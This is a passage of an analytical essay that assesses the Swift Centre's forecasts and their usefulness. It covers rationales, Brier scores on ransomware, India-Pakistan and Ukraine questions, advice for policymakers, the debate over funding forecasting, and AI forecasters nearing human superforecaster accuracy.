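The Centre's conclusion is less careful than the comments it draws on. Two forecasters said their estimates for the number of attacks had a fatter tail on the high side. In the conclusion, the Centre attributed this point to "several" forecasters and used it to warn of catastrophic events, but a year with 450 small attacks would be far into that tail without being a catastrophe. The Centre also wrote that one severe incident could dramatically skew the number of attacks, though one incident would normally add one report to a total of about 341. These slips matter because a busy official is more likely to read the conclusion than the comments.

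### The dispute over rationales

Dan Schwarz, who previously worked with forecasters at Google and Metaculus, thinks published forecasts rarely come with a usable rationale, meaning the written reasons, evidence and assumptions behind a probability. In *The Rationale-Shaped Hole At The Heart Of Forecasting* (2024), he asks for a list of key facts with links to primary sources, along with reasons and models.

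Schwarz has a more demanding standard for reasons. He would like forecasters who disagree to write a joint account, as pairs of opponents did in a 2019 contest on Scott Alexander's blog, where four of the eight pairs reached a shared conclusion. A joint account gives readers the result of the argument, whereas Schwarz compares a published crowd forecast to an unresolved debate. A model lets readers change a fact or a number and see how the answer changes. Schwarz quotes the forecaster Molly Hickman's warning that mathematics doesn't make a model right, though she thinks building one is nearly always worth the effort.

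Schwarz blames tournaments for the shortage, because they pose so many questions that few people can spend ten hours on each. A contestant gains more from getting another question roughly right than from understanding one deeply. Schwarz once spent half a day on a single Supreme Court case he considered easy, and his models were still improving when he stopped.

His examples of thin explanation include the Centre's forecasts of AI capabilities for Google DeepMind, which appeared in a DeepMind paper in March 2024. He calls these forecasts "provocative but shallow". He supposes that the forecasters and the company's experts had good discussions in private, but says the public saw only a few points of disagreement, without a complete argument or model.

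Schwarz co-founded FutureSearch, which uses AI to produce forecasts with reasons and models for its clients, so he has a commercial interest here. He also acknowledges that the Centre gives its clients justifications privately, so his criticism is mainly about what outsiders can learn.

In the discussion below his post, one commenter replied that rationales take a lot of effort to write and that numbers are useful on their own. People defer to weather forecasts without studying the meteorology because the forecasters have a track record. Even without a track record, a change in the numbers can show that opinion has shifted, and two people can compare their numbers to find where a conversation would be worthwhile. The commenter also suspected that some officials ask for reasons because they don't trust the forecasts. If so, they might simply distrust reasons written by AI as well.

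Schwarz accepted that shifts were probably the best case for presenting numbers alone. But he doubted that election odds help anyone much, since most people prepare for every outcome, and a campaign deciding where to advertise needs a model of how voters behave. In his experience, senior people glance at a chart of the forecasters' calibration, nod, and ask how they should use the forecast.

A FutureSearch employee added the more technical argument that knowing forecasters' reasons helps in combining their estimates. Suppose two forecasters start at 50% and each moves to 70%. If they relied on entirely separate evidence, the odds multiply, (7/3) × (7/3) = 49/9, and the combined probability is 84%. If they read the same article, the combined probability should stay at 70%. A reader who sees only the estimates can't tell which case applies. On the ransomware panel, for example, the forecasters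 who calculated 17% and 22.8% were working from the same few attacks, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

The ransomware report is fairly good on facts by Schwarz's standard. Readers get the NCSC's totals and the past attacks, and they learn where figures are missing. But some of the evidence is weak. One forecaster supported the idea that AI was driving attacks up by citing an interview in which Amazon's security chief said that attacks of all kinds had risen from about 100 million a day to 750 million during 2024. Reports of ransomware to the NCSC rose by only 6.7% in the year to August 2024, which overlaps with much of that period, so the rise in all attacks is a poor guide to the rise in reported ransomware.

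The reasons only partly meet his standard. The Centre quotes the dissenters fairly, including one who doubted that the war in Ukraine had much effect because attacks seemed to level off around 2022. But it doesn't resolve the disagreements. The forecasters could probably have settled whether four or six past attacks counted by going through the list together, and the Centre doesn't identify the two in dispute.

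Only the outage question has anything like a model. A reader who thinks that five attacks should count can put five into the formula and get 19%. But the Centre gives no figures to justify the last step, from the base rates down to 13%, so a reader who disagrees with that step can't tell how much to change the forecast. The AI forecast needed a model more. Better AI would have to reach criminals, they would have to use it successfully, and the victims would have to report the attacks, and the Centre gives no estimate for any of these steps. The panel had only a handful of questions, so it didn't have the excuse tournament forecasters have, that there are too many to model, although the Centre doesn't disclose how much time it paid for.

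### What clients receive

The Swift Centre says that private clients who use its outsourced forecasting can read the forecasters' analysis on its platform while the forecasters work, ask questions and clear up misunderstandings. This answers part of Schwarz's complaint, because clients can ask about whatever the written report leaves out, but they could also influence the forecasters.

In other arrangements, the client's staff do some of the forecasting. With Metrea Aerospace, the Centre formed a temporary team of its own forecasters and the company's risk experts, held workshops online and in person, and wrote a final report on risks in a volatile region. Metrea's Christian Holland praised the team for working out what the probabilities would mean for the business, and said the process had been good calibration training for the company's staff.

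For Open Nuclear Network, the Centre mostly ran the process. The client had gathered technical experts at a conference, and the Centre taught them some forecasting principles, gave them calibration exercises and introduced them to its software before asking for their estimates. The Centre says the estimates informed the client's response to risks over several years. Its interactive charts usually show the forecasters' comments, but it turned them off in the public version of this chart. The panel's record is also less relevant here, because the accuracy of the estimates depended on the experts at the conference.

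Longterm Wiki's *Swift Centre* page (2026) describes these services as stages of one package: training, workshops for the client's staff, joint estimates with experts the client nominates, and a report that states the reasons for the estimates, followed by monitoring and periodic updates. A client that buys the whole package could end up with staff who can do some of the work themselves.

There is little evidence of work for British government bodies. James Newport, who posts online as JamesN, says in his profile that he has led projects with the UK government. Longterm Wiki lists the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and Oxfordshire County Council as clients, citing the Centre's home page, but doesn't describe what either asked for. The wiki is also not very reliable, since it describes a career at Transport Canada that doesn't match Newport's own account. Open Philanthropy's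 grant for workshops with policymakers is better documented, but the grant record only describes what was planned.

### Advice that an official can use

Newport now thinks a government needs more than a good forecast with good reasons. In *Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers* (2026), he repeats Story's complaint about precise but irrelevant questions and accuses forecasters of "a fetish for resolution criteria". The ransomware report is a partial counterexample, because its subject was plainly relevant and some of its worst problems came from a leaderboard that might not be updated and an outage question with no clear source.

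His alternative is to write the advice as well. In *Bridging the Gap on AI Safety Policy* (2026), Newport describes a typical official as having 15 minutes to read a brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation. He traces a policy from when someone notices a problem, through publicity, monitoring and a minister's request for options, to advice, a decision and implementation. He argues that most work on AI safety policy stops at publicity. He thinks outsiders would do better to hand over finished advice or even a draft law, because ideas lose their meaning and priority as they pass from one group to the next. He says this has been very successful for him but gives no examples.

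In February 2026 the Centre tested the idea with a competition. It published forecasts on five AI scenarios, including the growing ability of AI systems to act on their own, effects on the workforce, and autonomous weapons. Newport supplied a four-page template modelled on the briefs that political leaders receive, and entrants had to set out options and recommend one to a named leader. The Centre received 29 briefs and put them on a public dashboard with the forecasts. One covered India's exposure to a crash in the market for AI chips, and another covered British military doctrine on autonomous weapons. Judges with experience in fields including energy, national security and AI policy graded the briefs. In April Newport was planning to help the best entrants reach decision makers.

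Newport describes policy as two predictions, one about what is likely to happen and one about how an intervention would change it. His template covers the second, which the ransomware report lacks. The ransomware panel estimated a 13% chance of a long outage but not how far that would fall if, say, hospitals had to keep offline copies of their records. The Centre's closing advice was to be vigilant and collect better data. In the competition, entrants had to work out the effects of their own proposals, so the Centre left the harder prediction to people who were not necessarily experienced forecasters. The competition also had no group writing briefs without the forecasts, so it can't show whether the forecasts improved the advice.

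## What the record shows about accuracy and usefulness

According to Longterm Wiki, the Swift Centre reviewed its public forecasts for 2025 and got an average Brier score (lower is better) of 0.115 on the 13 that had resolved. The wiki counts forecasts on India and Pakistan and on H5N1 bird flu as successes, and one on growth in liquefied natural gas as a miss. Its figures need some caution because the site also wrongly says that Newport worked at Transport Canada. Newport (2026) claims the same two successes in an UnHerd article but gives no score. He adds that the Centre expected the oil market to withstand the conflict between Israel and Iran, and saw the rising risk of American involvement in Venezuela weeks before the mainstream press did.

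### What a score of 0.115 can show

A score of 0.115 could be excellent or mediocre, depending on the questions. Someone who knew nothing about the subjects and said 10% every time would score about 0.07 on 13 questions if one of the events happened, 0.13 if two did, and 0.19 if three did. If every event had a 13% chance, a forecaster who knew this would average 0.113 in the long run. If every event had a 50% chance, even the best forecaster would average 0.25. Three of the four successes that Newport lists are about events that did not happen, which suggests that the Centre asked about many unlikely events.

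Longterm Wiki also reports that the Centre compares its score with those of the top 2% of forecasters. This comparison is only valid if both groups answered the same questions. Entropic Thoughts' *ACX 2025 Prediction Contest Retrospective* lists one forecaster's results across several contests. A score of 0.20 earned 17th place out of 1,002 in one contest, within the top 2%, while a better score of 0.17 earned only 31st place out of 842 in another, which is outside the top 2%. The superforecasters' tournament average, about 0.125 on the usual scale, is no better as a benchmark, because luck could easily produce a gap of 0.01 on 13 questions.

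A fair test needs rival forecasts made on the same questions at the same time, and far more than 13 questions. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites an estimate that a forecaster with a lot of random error would still beat a perfect one in 24% of 50-question tournaments. The forecasts must be made at the same time because most questions get easier as the deadline approaches. On the RAND Forecasting Initiative's question *Will hostilities between Pakistan and India result in at least 100 total uniformed casualties*, which covered June to September 2025, the crowd correctly forecast 0%, but this was its last figure before the question closed.

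Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* offers a fairer test by comparing 421 people on a shared set of questions. The Centre could get some of the same benefit with little effort by noting the Metaculus forecast or market price for the same question alongside its own forecast.

### Grading individual forecasts

On 5 May 2025, after militants killed 26 civilians in Kashmir, UnHerd (2025) published the Centre's forecasts on India and Pakistan. The panel put the chance of at least 100 "uniformed casualties" before 15 May at 8.5%. For each of the other questions, it gave one forecast if casualties reached that level by then and another if they did not.

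India attacked two days later. Ahuja and White (2025), in *The India-Pakistan Crisis Reveals Shifting Geopolitical Realities*, call the fighting the most serious between the two countries in more than 50 years, but a ceasefire came on 10 May. Whether the Centre correctly forecast no "significant war", as Newport claims, therefore depends on what counts as significant.

The score depends on whether casualties include the wounded. Pakistan's military reported 11 of its personnel killed and 78 wounded, and India reported five soldiers killed. The 16 deaths are far below 100, but militaries normally count the wounded as casualties too, which brings the total to 94 before adding any wounded Indian soldiers. The table gives the Centre's Brier scores under both definitions. India kept the Indus Waters Treaty, which divides the region's river water, suspended for the rest of the year.

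| Question | Forecast and score if casualties stayed below 100 | Forecast and score if they reached 100 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 100 uniformed casualties before 15 May | 8.5%, 0.007 | 8.5%, 0.837 |
| More than 1,000 uniformed deaths before 30 June | 2.3%, 0.001 | 19%, 0.036 |
| Treaty fully reinstated by the end of 2025 | 67%, 0.449 | 22%, 0.048 |
| Either country uses a nuclear weapon | 0.1%, 0.000 | 3.3%, 0.001 |
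| Average | 0.114 | 0.231 |

By "casualties" the forecasters evidently meant deaths, because they calculated their base rates from deaths in earlier conflicts. If the question is scored that way, the Centre did well on the war and badly on the treaty, and the treaty forecast accounts for nearly all of its average score of 0.114. The average is twice as bad under the other interpretation. If the casualty question is among the 13 in the Centre's review, the choice of interpretation could change the overall score of 0.115 by 0.064, which is more than half.

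The nuclear forecasts are even harder to judge. Nobody had used a nuclear weapon in Europe by 30 April 2023, so the panel's 9% forecast scores 0.008 and its later 4% forecast scores 0.002. But no explosion was the most likely outcome whether the true risk was 9% or 1%, so the scores can't show whether the panel was right or overestimated the risk ninefold.

The panel's forecasts about the war itself mattered more. It gave Ukraine a 71% chance of retaking Sievierodonetsk by 1 April 2023, and lower chances for the other three cities and the two pairs of regions. Ukraine retook none of them. The six forecasts have an average score of 0.18, and the one on Sievierodonetsk scores 0.50, worse than a 50% forecast would have. The panel was too optimistic about Ukraine's advance, but the same stalled front decided all six questions, so they are closer to one test than to six.

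Ukraine retook none of these places, so nobody can ever score the panel's estimates of the nuclear risk in the month after each recapture. The same is true of its forecasts for the 90 days after a detonation. This is a serious limitation for the Centre, which treats conditional forecasts as the most useful kind. It can build a record on them only by asking many conditional questions, including some whose conditions come true.

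The ransomware forecasts have different problems. The panel put the chance of a week-long outage of critical infrastructure at 13%, with no clear source to settle the question. In April 2025 a ransomware attack led Marks & Spencer, a large British food and clothing retailer, to stop taking online orders for more than six weeks. Food is one of the UK's critical sectors, but the shops stayed open, so a judge could reasonably rule either way. The forecast scores 0.02 if the answer is no and 0.76 if it is yes. The Cybench forecast partly tests how promptly Cybench's owners updated their leaderboard, which is of little interest to a client.

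The Centre's public list for 2026 can't be scored because Newport sets out ten questions to watch without giving probabilities. At least two now have answers. He asked whether any of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX would go public, and Anthropic did so in November, according to the Associated Press (November 2026) in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. He also asked whether an AI system would pass 85% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles. GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Some of the Centre's forecasters had expected AI to reach that threshold and others had expected progress to flatten, but without numbers nobody can tell which way the panel leaned. Philip Tetlock criticises experts for the same habit, according to Harvard Kennedy School (2026), because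 their phrase "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from 20% to 80%.

### Whether the forecasts change decisions

An accurate forecast can still be useless. Suppose a firm can spend £100,000 to prevent a £1 million loss, which is worthwhile if the chance of the loss is above 10%. If the firm already believes the chance is 13%, it would spend the money with or without an accurate forecast of 17%. An accurate forecast of 7% would stop it from spending £100,000 to avoid an expected loss of £70,000, so that forecast is worth £30,000.

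Story complained in 2022 that forecasts rarely changed what anyone did. In *Michael Story on Making Useful Forecasts*, he treats willingness to pay as a test of usefulness, arguing that forecasters are wasting their time if their information costs more than it is worth to the person using it. The Centre seems to pass this test, since Newport says client projects provide most of its income. But clients pay before they know what a forecast is worth, and they may be paying for the training or for support for a decision they have already made. Repeat business is better evidence, and the Centre's work for Open Nuclear Network lasted several years.

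The strongest evidence would be a client's account of what it had planned to do, what the Centre forecast, and what it did instead. No such account seems to be public. Metrea Aerospace praised the process and the training. The responses that the Centre says it "informed" at Open Nuclear Network might have been the same without the Centre's work.

### The case against funding forecasting

*Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, the April 2026 essay whose account of the Centre's income Newport corrected, extends Story's complaint to the whole field. Its author estimates that funders in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, have put nearly $100 million into forecasting. Elsewhere the movement can point to hundreds of millions of hens freed from cages and about 200,000 lives saved from malaria, but the author sees very little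 evidence that forecasts have led to demonstrably better decisions. The author argues that funders can reasonably back long shots but should stop when the results don't come, and suspects that they continue because forecasting is fun and has become part of the movement's culture.

The author also argues that if forecasts were so valuable, most of the money would have gone to forecasting teams or to markets on important questions, but it went to platforms and tools. This criticism applies less to the Centre, which sells forecasts. Newport largely agreed with the criticism of platforms and research. He replied that nobody had funded the work of applying forecasts inside institutions, so the field's poor results are little evidence about whether that work is useful. As evidence, he mentioned work for leading AI companies, advice to a UK minister's team on a central policy, and an upcoming secondment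 to an influential decision-making committee. He couldn't give details about the AI companies. These examples suggest that the Centre has access to decision-makers, but they don't show that its advice changed anything.

The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, also replied that much of the impact was confidential, but gave one example that outsiders can check. In a tournament on existential risk, the institute's forecasters predicted that AI would soon master most existing benchmarks. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, cited the tournament when it invited proposals for better benchmarks. The chief executive says the institute was told that the forecasts had played a part in that decision. This is a modest result, but it links a forecast to a particular decision, and the Centre has published nothing as definite.

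A researcher at Founders Pledge, which has made many forecasting grants, offered a different defence. The researcher had looked into a grant for a forecasting team at a security think tank, and almost everyone interviewed saw good forecasts as practically a side effect. They valued having to write useful questions, bring disagreements into the open and break their reasoning into steps. The researcher knows of no important institution that would act differently on 63% than on 65%. If this is right, the Centre's workshops may be worth more than its published numbers, and its Brier score is a poor measure of its value. But the Centre would then need evidence beyond client satisfaction that the process improves decisions. An economist in the same discussion was planning a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions, which could provide such evidence.

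Commenters reported that Coefficient Giving had closed its forecasting fund, which granted $15.9 million in 2025, but they expected some forecasting grants to continue through other funds.

### AI forecasters and the price of a human panel

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on ordinary questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters led by 0.017 Brier points on ForecastBench, the institute's running comparison, a lead equal to about a year of AI progress. By July 2026, the institute had published an update titled *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

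*Not So Fast*, by Story's former company Good Judgment, objects that the superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving and answer newer questions. The institute adjusts scores for difficulty, but that is a weaker test than having both sides answer the same questions. The objection is sound, though Good Judgment has an interest here because it sells human forecasts.

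*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a more direct test, run by Metaculus, in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points a question. That gap is far too small to distinguish from luck. A year earlier, the professionals had led by about 20 points. People still took the top four places in the individual ranking.

Robert de Neufville, who interviewed Story and forecasts for the Centre, has changed his mind about AI forecasting too. In 2025 he thought AI couldn't compete with the best people on political and social questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he writes that it is now close to human performance. He has been working with an AI forecasting company.

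A forecaster who matches the best people may still add little. On some ForecastBench questions, forecasters are given the current price from a prediction market. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that none of the forecasters tested, human or AI, reliably beat that price. A client whose question already has an actively traded market may not need a human or AI forecaster, but few clients' questions have one.

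Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive thinks AI may soon make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper. The firm in the earlier example should not pay a panel £40,000 for a forecast worth £30,000, but it should pay £400 for an equally good one from AI. Forecasts this cheap would be worth buying for many decisions that could never justify a panel, and human forecasters would find it hard to charge much for probabilities on clear questions.

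Conditional forecasting may not protect the Centre from competition with AI. Alexander lists it among the things AI has yet to prove it can do, but the Centre's panel has hardly proved it either, because so few of its conditions came true. AI can also produce huge numbers of conditional forecasts, which would give it a testable record much sooner.

The Centre has a better chance with the work that comes before estimating a probability. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, told the Harvard audience that forecasting research should start from questions that policymakers care about, which is close to what Story originally wanted from the Centre. Someone has to find out what a minister is worried about and which options are open, and officials may tell a trusted adviser things they wouldn't type into a machine. The adviser could then get the probabilities from an AI system. Juliette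 Kayyem, a former US homeland security official on the same panel, wanted people to stay responsible for consequential decisions, and officials could still do that if the 13% came from a machine.
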